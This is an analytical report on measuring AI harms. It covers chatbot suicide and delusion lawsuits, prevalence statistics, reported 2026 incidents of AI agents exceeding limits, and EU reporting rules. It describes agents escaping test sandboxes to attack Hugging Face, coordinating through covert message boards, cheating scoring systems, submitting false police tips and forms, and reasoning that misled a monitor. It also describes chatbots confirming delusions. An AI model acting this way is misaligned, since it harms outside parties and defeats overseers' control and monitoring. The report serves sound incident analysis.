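The cases probably involve several failure modes. Stopping the conversation and bringing in a human once a user stated an intention to die might have helped Raine. It would not obviously have helped Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit for Soelberg's estate continue alongside the state case over his mother's death. He reasoned that whether the model fed delusions that caused her death and whether it caused her son's suicide were not necessarily the same question, according to Legal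 Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Another suit concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, whose parents say ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication and advised her not to tell her doctors.

A less sycophantic model might have helped in all three cases, which is the best reason to treat them as one recurring failure. But "less sycophantic" is almost as vague a remedy as "more careful". An engineer would need to build and test separate checks for suicidal intent, delusions and medical advice.

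Later cases also provide some evidence of whether OpenAI's remedies worked. The company updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. On 13 February 2026 it removed GPT-4o, the model behind many of the complaints, from its consumer app, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that, according to his parents, he had asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days earlier and OpenAI alerted nobody. If their account is accurate, the failure still occurred after both changes, though one case cannot show whether it had become rarer.

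His parents' suit was one of four that private plaintiffs filed in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, the same day that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the lawyers expect the four private cases to join the coordinated proceeding. The allegations remain unproven.

### What providers have counted

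OpenAI gave its first detailed estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a statement of 27 October 2025.

| What the user's messages suggest | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
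| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Adding the rows would count some people more than once, because one person may show several of these signs. The figures count people in distress, whether ChatGPT helped them, harmed them or had no effect. Some people in any large population will have suicidal thoughts, so the 0.15% is not evidence that ChatGPT causes them.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week but did not update the October percentages. If those percentages still held, about 1.35 million people a week would be showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 would be showing possible signs of psychosis or mania.

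Anthropic's largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), used language models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for their potential to distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. It found severe potential for "reality distortion" in 0.076% of them, about one in 1,300, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion about a government plot. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

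The researchers chose the word "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a person did next. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. They consider this a minimum, since people who come to harm may never return to tell the chatbot. In separate user-rating data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more thumbs-up than average. The same tendency may explain why people rated the flattering GPT-4o update well.

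The two studies can't be used to check each other. OpenAI's main figures are shares of weekly users, while Anthropic's are shares of conversations. If every user had 20 conversations a week and 0.15% of users mentioned suicidal plans in just one of them, only 0.0075% of conversations would include such a mention. The companies also looked for different things, and Anthropic's vulnerability figure covers many troubles besides suicide.

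### What automatic detection measures

The results of classifiers that look for conversations about suicide or self-harm depend heavily on their instructions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) counts a message as suicidal only if the user explicitly expresses a present or future wish, intention or plan, and it excludes past intent and song lyrics. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) separates self-harm from suicidal thoughts because people often hurt themselves without wanting to die. It puts past thoughts of wanting to be dead at level 1, present ones at level 2, and cases with further warning signs, such as planning, at levels 3 and 4. According to *Protecting the well-being of our users*, Anthropic's classifier also flags fiction about suicide.

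The first rule would therefore not count a woman who writes that last year she wanted to die, while the second would put her at level 1. A novelist drafting a suicide scene would set off Anthropic's classifier and probably neither of the others. Anthropic's broad rule suits its purpose of showing a banner with helplines, because an unnecessary banner does little damage, but it would be a poor measure of how many people are at risk.

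Classification errors also matter more when the event is rare. Suppose that 1,500 of a million conversations (0.15%) involve suicidal planning, and that a classifier catches 90% of them (1,350) but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest (about 4,990). Only about one in five of the 6,340 flagged conversations would be genuine, and an analyst who counted every flag as a case would report about four times the true number. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more people in danger. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and says that even small differences in method can significantly change its numbers.

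Sharma and colleagues compared their classifier's ratings with human ratings, and more than 95% were within one level of each other. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because the classifier could count a conversation as severe when a person had rated it "moderate", and the two ratings would still be treated as agreeing. Their first screening step also missed slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations.

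Even a perfect classifier of users' messages would only find expressions of distress. A separate judgement is needed on whether the chatbot answered badly, and clinicians who scored such answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The transcript cannot establish whether the person later came to harm or whether the answer contributed. Danger may also build up over several chats that each look mild. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that it is researching safeguards that work across conversations, and that its classifier has sometimes underestimated how serious content was.

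Detection also doesn't help unless it leads to action. If the Raine complaint is right about the 377 flagged messages, OpenAI's system detected the danger many times, but the response failed.

### A question that fixes what to count

Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate the harm despite these gaps. Their method starts with a "monitoring question" in four parts, which they call SORT. For self-harm, they fill in the parts as follows:

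- **Subject:** conversations between people in the United States and chatbots.
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.
- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages these, or fails to discourage them.
- **Timeframe:** a calendar year, with 2024 compared to 2025.

The subject and the opportunity together define exposure, and the risk event defines harm. Writing down all three makes it possible to see choices that are hidden in an incident count. Here the unit is a conversation, so one person who has a hundred harmful conversations counts a hundred times. An analyst who cared most about teenagers would write a different question and might well get a different answer.

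The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for each period, using the best of four tiers of evidence:

| Tier | Method | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Someone already records it, as with crash reports |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | Surveys, user numbers or company statements cover parts of the question |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Public figures can't support even a rough estimate |
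| 4 | Abstain | The experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree |

The weaker of the two estimates sets the confidence of the whole result. The directions of the harm rate and of exposure then place the question in one of four trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm rate rising** | Escalating: respond urgently | Concentrating: protect the people still affected |
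| **Harm rate falling** | Mitigating: keep monitoring closely | Receding: continue the present strategy |

If the evidence can't establish one of the directions, the result is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues count this as a finding because a government can learn from it which data to collect. Three of their five worked cases are unclassifiable: AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams. The trajectories require comparing only two periods, whereas other researchers tried six phases on self-driving cars.

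### The self-harm estimate, step by step

Mengesha and colleagues took their minimum from a search of the AI Incident Database, which found two entries for 2024, both individual suicides, and twelve for 2025. The 2025 entries were six individual cases, three safety tests that had drawn out bad answers, and three composite stories about many users. Two of the composite stories account for almost all of the assessed harm count of 10,014 to 110,025. One of these two relies on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, which is a count of people in distress, not of bad answers.

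This minimum is very weak evidence about the trend. The method's rules for database searches require the analyst to abstain if either period has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two. The researchers still count the minimum as some support for their main estimate because it moved in the same direction.

They used tier 2 for exposure, estimating from published user numbers and web traffic that chatbots had 34 million weekly users in the United States in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of users had a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's figure for explicit suicidal planning or intent. This gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

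To estimate harm, they needed the share of these conversations that went badly. They took it from OpenAI's tests of successive models and assumed 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled. The harm rate fell from 60% to 33%, about 0.56 times its earlier level. (The paper inverts this division, printing 3/1.7, but its result of 0.55 is nearly right.) Because the harm rate fell while exposure rose, the researchers classify the trend as "mitigating", with medium confidence.

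That confidence seems too high. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to draw out bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. ChatGPT probably failed in far fewer than 60% of real conversations about suicide, so the 2.4 million and the 4 million are not believable as totals.

The researchers argue that a constant bias matters less for trends, but that would help here only if the tests exaggerated every model's failures by the same factor, which there is reason to doubt. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built such tests around cases that its existing models were handling poorly. Older models were therefore bound to score badly, and engineers could target those cases when developing each new model. OpenAI's figures for the size of the improvement also differ. A fall from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction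 in bad answers, whereas clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the updated GPT-5 on difficult conversations found 52% fewer, which would have lowered a failure share of 60% to 29%.

The exposure estimate has a similar weakness. The researchers applied a single figure of 0.15%, published in October 2025, to both years, so their threefold rise in exposure reflects only growth in users. If people also became more willing to confide in chatbots, exposure grew by more than that. The classification combines the growth of ChatGPT and its rivals with OpenAI's test scores and uses no observations of harm.

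### How the uncertainty works

The paper also calculates how easily the classification could change. The analyst gives each of the four estimates an uncertainty factor, *u*. A factor of 2 means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate. Mengesha and colleagues chose 2 for both harm figures and 1.5 for both exposure figures, and describe these as rough judgements.

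A computer then draws random values for all four quantities many times over. It treats each as log-normal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, here with standard deviation ln *u* ÷ 1.96. For every draw it calculates two trends:

- exposure trend = ln(exposure in 2025 ÷ exposure in 2024)
- harm-rate trend = ln(harm in 2025 ÷ harm in 2024) − exposure trend

A trend between −0.05 and 0.05, a change of about 5% either way, counts as flat and makes the draw unclassifiable. By these formulas, about 82% of draws are mitigating, 14% are escalating and 4% are flat.

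The published weights are lower because the method then deducts for doubt about direction. Exposure rises in practically every draw, so only the harm rate matters for this step. The method subtracts the 14% of draws in which the harm rate rises from the 82% in which it falls, and divides the remaining 68% between "mitigating" and "escalating" in the same proportion. The rest goes to "unclassifiable", which gives 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable. The 58.6% is a deliberately cautious score, not the probability that the harm rate fell.

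With these factors, the harm rate in 2025 could have been anywhere from 18% to 173% of its 2024 level. The calculation also draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers had computed harm from exposure. An error in the number of users would change both and largely cancel out in the rate. The real source of doubt is the failure share, which the calculation doesn't include as a separate quantity.

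The same method gives a more certain result for self-driving cars, where federal reports provide the data on harm. Incidents involving injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. The incident rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, and the method assigned "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

### Is "mitigating" a fair label?

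Suppose people have 100,000 conversations about self-harm with chatbots in one year, and 1,000 of them do harm. The next year they have 200,000, and 1,500 do harm. The harm rate has fallen from 1% to 0.75%, so the correct label is "mitigating", although 500 more conversations did harm than in the year before.

An engineer has good reason to accept the label. Engineers need to know whether the current model is safer than the last one, and a total that grows with the number of users doesn't show this. A health department has to plan for everyone who needs help, so the extra 500 matter more to it than the better rate. Mengesha and colleagues say that a mitigating trajectory can coincide with large and growing harm, and that readers should always look at the underlying estimates. A full account would also subtract any harm that chatbots prevent, which nobody has measured.

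The word also suggests that safeguards caused the improvement. In the example, the first 100,000 conversations might go badly 1% of the time in both years, while the 100,000 new ones come from people in less danger and go badly 0.5% of the time. That makes 1,000 plus 500 harmful conversations, the same numbers as above, without any change to the chatbot. A classifier that began to flag milder conversations could produce the same effect.

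"Lower rate, higher total" would be a clumsier label than "mitigating", but fairer. It would also stop a provider from quoting "mitigating" as an official verdict that its product was causing less harm. If the rate levelled off, the harm would be ongoing, and a regulator would need a limit on how much to tolerate more than it would need a trend.

Annual figures can also conceal a short, severe failure. A comparison of 2024 with 2025 would not reveal the five-day GPT-4o episode, for example.

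### Who can act

Providers can act fastest because they control the models and store the conversations. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify parents about a teenager's safety. It has since added a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. Staff review each case before ChatGPT sends an alert, and the contact doesn't receive the transcript, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*. Human review is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but the feature protects only people who have set it up.

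Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, shows its helpline banner, and has a separate procedure for concerns raised by users or third parties. Its tests suggest that long conversations are still harder to handle than single messages. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 86% of longer test conversations. The figures for an earlier model, Opus 4.1, were 97.2% and 56%. Several of the lawsuits concern conversations that went on for weeks or months, so a provider that tested only single messages would have missed much of the danger.

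Courts can award damages and make a company hand over evidence that outsiders would not otherwise see. So far they have mostly ruled on procedural questions. They have yet to decide whether a chatbot is a product, which would bring it under product liability law, or a service, as OpenAI argues. Lawyers disagree about what the Character.AI case decided. National Law Review says the court treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq says it left the question open. Judges may also have to rule on whether the constitutional right to free speech covers a chatbot's answers, and whether those answers fall under Section 230, a law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

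Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on behalf of the public in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed in October, each in their own state's courts. Their main claim is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was not. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) points out that the eight states sued without waiting for federal rules on AI. A claim about misleading advertising is probably easier to prove than a claim that ChatGPT caused a particular death. It also suits a recurring failure better, because the state can rely on what the company told everyone.

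Federal regulators have done less. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. Mengesha and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental health disorder. People confide in general-purpose chatbots anyway. In an October 2025 survey they cite, 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week.

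## Unintended agent actions at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Besides giving harmful answers, as a chatbot can, an agent can act on systems whose owners have never used it. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

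The website's filter marked the tip as spam, so homicide investigators never received it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable, though the full delay was closer to twelve weeks. They had the tip in their records throughout. But Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model had left the name and contact fields blank. The police therefore had no obvious way to tell that the tip came from an AI company's test.

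### The other cases in Anthropic's October report

Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October along with other unintended actions on real websites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the company describes most of them as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. One model ran commands on a university's server to finish a calculation. Another obtained public data that a state agency normally charges for. Several submitted real forms, including 20 visa applications to the US State Department, which processed none of them.

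Reports differ on when the model sent those applications. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* dates 19 of them to August and the other to May but doesn't give a year. The conservative site PJ Media dates the 19 to August 2025 in *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). If PJ Media is right, those 19 went unnoticed for more than a year.

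The unwanted form submissions don't all have the same remedy, even though they look like one recurring failure. A rule against submitting forms might have prevented the Philadelphia tip. In another test, Haiku 4.5 had already been told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form by mistake because it expected one more confirmation page. Anthropic addressed both cases by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. However, it can no longer test how its models behave on real websites, where the problem appeared.

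Anthropic informed the agencies involved and the White House. The administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, replied that notifying victims and repairing harm were "not optional", but did not specify a penalty. OpenAI had disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. Its agents had also interacted in unforeseen ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

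### The intrusion into Hugging Face

An attack by OpenAI's agents prompted the search in which Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip. On 8 July, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work separately in sealed environments, but some got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Investigators traced the first action to 9 July. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and the company cut them off on 13 July. The attack lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the company had to correct its wording on this point. The difference matters when deciding which logs to search.

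Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents. Most failed, and the agents only simulated the destructive commands they sent to its cloud services, according to Fortune (2026). But the agents got into Hugging Face's data-processing pipeline and internal computer clusters, and the company advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security signals, and a connection between several signals revealed the intrusion. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found supporting evidence in its own logs two or three days later, according to a timeline by the security firm Rescana. It published its first account on 21 July. If Hugging Face's monitoring had been weaker, OpenAI might have had no reason to check its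 logs.

OpenAI's technical report describes earlier signs of trouble inside the company. Agents communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in early July. Both events deserved investigation as hazards, even if they harmed no one outside the company. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later asked two outside organisations to examine the attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the activity in May.

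### From two agents to 1,200

In late July, the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) attributed the intrusion to two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI had not released. These are two models, and there may have been more than two agents, because a company can run one model as thousands of agents at once.

The outside investigators were METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In August, METR (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face.

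The attack grew out of a wider effort to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, explains that within four hours the agents developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the results. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that created the board handed its work to a successor with a larger computing budget, which then assigned jobs to other agents.

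After the count was revised from two agents to 700, investigators had to find out how the plan had spread, as well as why each agent had attacked. Stopping one agent would probably have achieved little, since others had its notes and could continue the work. OpenAI needed to monitor both the behaviour of each agent and the communication between them.

### How Anthropic's search widened

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic suspended its hacking tests and began reviewing past ones. By the next day, it had found three incidents. In each, Anthropic had told a model that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to find a hidden piece of data. A configuration error had left the internet connection open, and the models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems.

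Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the effects:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs. It obtained credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude took and used.
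- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything, so the incidents might have stayed hidden without the review. Over the next two months, Anthropic repeatedly widened the search.

| When Anthropic searched (2026) | What it searched | What it found |
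|---|---|---|
| From 23 July | 141,006 runs of hacking tests | Six problem runs in three incidents |
| August | Test records that the first search had missed | A fourth incident, from January |
| By 9 September | About 481 million transcripts, including many from other tests and from training | The same four incidents and none as severe |
| By 9 October | A wide range of cases where Claude could have reached the internet, now including less severe ones | The false tip, the visa forms and other unintended actions |

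Anthropic found the fourth incident by chance while gathering records for an outside investigation by METR, when it noticed a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. Until then, it had believed that the earliest incidents dated from April. The search for less severe cases shows how much a review's results depend on its threshold, because the Philadelphia tip would not have counted under the July standard.

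The search of 481 million transcripts found no further severe case, but it may have missed some. A first automatic scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. When Anthropic tested another monitor built on Claude, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions Mythos 5 took in the package incident, because the model's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. The search did find the Mythos 5 incident again, so it could detect such a case, but it might still have missed a transcript with equally convincing reasoning.

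Anthropic has since added a classifier that monitors models during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, if a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a monitor could have stopped the incidents found in July while they were happening.

### Why one failure in 23,500 runs can be severe

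Anthropic's first review found six problem runs among 141,006:

141,006 ÷ 6 ≈ 23,500

That is about one failure in 23,500 runs, or one incident in 47,000. Neither figure is final, because the fourth incident added a seventh failed run and an unpublished number of runs without problems. Seven failures in the 481 million transcripts is about one in 69 million, but in many of those transcripts nobody had asked Claude to attack anything.

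BTW Media warns against using the 141,006 runs to calculate a general failure rate, since they differed in model, date, test and configuration. Four of the six problem runs came from a single test whose fictional target shared its name with a real company. If Anthropic had run that test only eight times, half of its runs would have been problem runs, which the overall rate would not show.

The rate was much higher in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, about one in five. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access for the test. Neither rate measures how often Claude would behave this way for ordinary customers, because they don't usually ask it to break into a network.

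The failures in Anthropic's tests were rare, but one of them was enough to run malicious code on 15 outside systems. Each run also involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a single failure could include many harmful actions. And companies run agents in very large numbers. At a rate of one in 23,500, a company that ran 50,000 agents would expect about two failures. The chance of at least one would be:

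1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^50,000 ≈ 88%

This calculation assumes that each agent fails independently. The agents at OpenAI shared their discoveries, so one agent's success could help hundreds of others. A company running such a group might see no failures for a long time and then hundreds in a week, and the average rate would describe neither period well.

People also disagree about whether severity should reflect only the damage done. Hugging Face contained the intrusion within days, but one investigator called it "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence. A severity score based only on damage would leave out this concern about what a similar group of agents might do next time.

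### Thousands of agents on a German wiki

An even larger group of agents had turned DseWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers, into a message board. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers from a group called the Nightingale collective attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. These edits were spread over 4,584 pages and dated from 11 May to 2 July 2026.

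Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board* reports more than 15,000 edits, while ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports nearly 17,000 by agents. The edits are attributed to OpenAI partly because about 98.5% of those in the larger count came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI often uses. That is weak evidence on its own, because many other companies use Azure. Techzine also relays a claim by Reuters' sources that OpenAI had known about the activity for weeks, which is more convincing.

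In May 2026, RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, suspended new account sign-ups after an attack, and its maintainers removed more than 120 malicious packages, according to Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack*. One maintainer described a coordinated campaign through newly created accounts. Either AI agents or people using ordinary scripts could have run such a campaign, so the volume of activity is not enough to classify the case as an agent incident.

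A human moderator on DseWiki noticed the edits on 2 June and began deleting them as spam. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. When the agents detected that pages were disappearing, they made backup copies and warned one another. The activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down, and returned briefly on 1 and 2 July.

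The moderator could see unwanted edits but had little chance of working out whose agents had made them or why. Outside researchers could later reconstruct the events because the agents had written to one another on a public site. The researchers made the case public, and Fortune (2026) reports that the case led New York legislator Alex Bores to ask whether OpenAI had deliberately withheld information from Congress.

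### One incident, thousands or a collective failure?

The AI Incident Database lists the whole episode as one incident, number 1668, on its page *DSEWiki*. It also lists the Hugging Face intrusion as one incident, number 1604, with 12 reports attached. Counting models, agents or actions instead of incidents gives very different totals.

| Case | Models | Agents or runs | Actions | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
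| Philadelphia tip | 1 | 1 | 1 form | 1 |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | 4 | 7 runs | No total published | 4 |
| Hugging Face | At least 2 | About 700 attackers | About 17,600 | 1 |
| DseWiki | No total published | 3,103 | 14,666 edits | 1 |

Counting each DseWiki agent as a separate incident would hide the most important fact about the case, which is that the agents were communicating. Each agent made only 4.7 edits on average, so an engineer who read one agent's log might see five odd changes to an obscure wiki and take no further action. Researchers saw the scale and purpose of the activity only when they combined messages from thousands of agents.

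A single entry has the opposite weakness, because it counts 3,103 agents the same as one false tip. It would therefore be most useful to record one incident, along with how many agents took part, how many actions they took and whether they influenced one another. Anthropic found no coordination in its hacking tests. Its seven runs are best described as a recurring failure, since they all involved the same configuration error.

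Whether the DseWiki and Hugging Face incidents were systemic failures depends on what counts as a system. If each agent is a system, then many systems influenced one another and failed together, which fits the definition. But OpenAI ran the agents and could stop them, so they could also be treated as one large system that failed once. The single-system description is better for deciding who had to act, but less useful for finding the cause because it omits how the behaviour spread. Controlled experiments can study that spread more directly than a post-mortem can. The incidents are probably best described as systemic failures inside one company.

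The two cases share that label but differ in severity. The DseWiki agents filled a nearly abandoned site with thousands of unwanted edits and created work for its moderator. The group that broke into Hugging Face was smaller, but many AI developers depend on that company.

### Bad test conditions or bad judgement?

In July, Anthropic argued that its three incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of model alignment. A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Alignment concerns whether the model's own behaviour matches what people want. The company had misinformed the models about internet access and had not told them which systems were off limits. It also pointed out that its newest model had stopped without prompting.

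The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also emphasises the test conditions, because the same outside partner built the evaluations in which all four incidents occurred. On this view, the fault lay more with that partner than with the four models, and the remedy would be to check the partner's tests and close the connection.

By 9 September, however, Anthropic had changed its mind about the models. It still thought proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but said it had been wrong to draw strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what it wrote. It now identified two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task despite possible harm.

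Much of the evidence came from resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a transcript, sometimes after changing the information it sees. When researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same results without the earlier history. Those copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system, which suggests the model had been explaining the evidence away during the incident.

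Resampling also weakened the most reassuring argument from July, which relied on the research model having stopped. When researchers reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time. The company acknowledged that the original outcome may have been lucky.

The internet access in the British test was deliberate, which is further evidence against blaming only the configuration error. In Anthropic's simulations, which were designed to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. These figures are poor estimates of behaviour in ordinary use, partly because models that concluded the setting was fake were right. But they suggest that behaviour under similar conditions differs greatly between models.

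The cause of the OpenAI intrusion is less certain. OpenAI said its models were acting only to solve the evaluation. Anthropic tested eight of its regular models in a simplified copy of the attack, and none attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in task scoring attacked it in 38% of runs. This makes training that rewards cheating a plausible cause, but the experiment used Claude, so it is not evidence of how OpenAI trained its models.

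Both explanations of Anthropic's incidents are partly right, since either a closed connection or a more cautious model would have prevented the harm. Anthropic could limit its review to tests with the same fault if the configuration error were the only cause, but if the models' judgement also contributed, the failure could recur wherever people use the models. The October cases support a wider review, because one occurred while an Anthropic researcher was using Claude for internal work, outside any evaluation.

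The remaining dispute is partly about who gets to investigate. In September, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it.

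## Reporting laws in the EU, California and New York

Anthropic chose to let METR investigate its four incidents. Reporting laws take part of that choice away from companies. Each law determines which failures a company must report, how soon and to whom, and what the authority can do afterwards. The company decides whether to disclose failures below the threshold, unless somebody else makes them public.

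### The EU's four harms

Under Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

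The word "indirectly" broadens the definition. A patient's death can count if a doctor relied on hospital software that ranked her as less urgent than she was, even though the doctor made the decision. The word "irreversible" narrows the definition, so a day-long power cut that leaves no permanent damage might not qualify, however many homes lose electricity. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that the Act defines many of these terms vaguely or not at all, which makes it hard for companies to design reporting procedures.

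Two reporting duties depend on this definition. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses credit. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does. Providers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

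| What happened | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| "Widespread infringement" of EU law across several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | Not listed | 5 days |
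| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days | 15 days |

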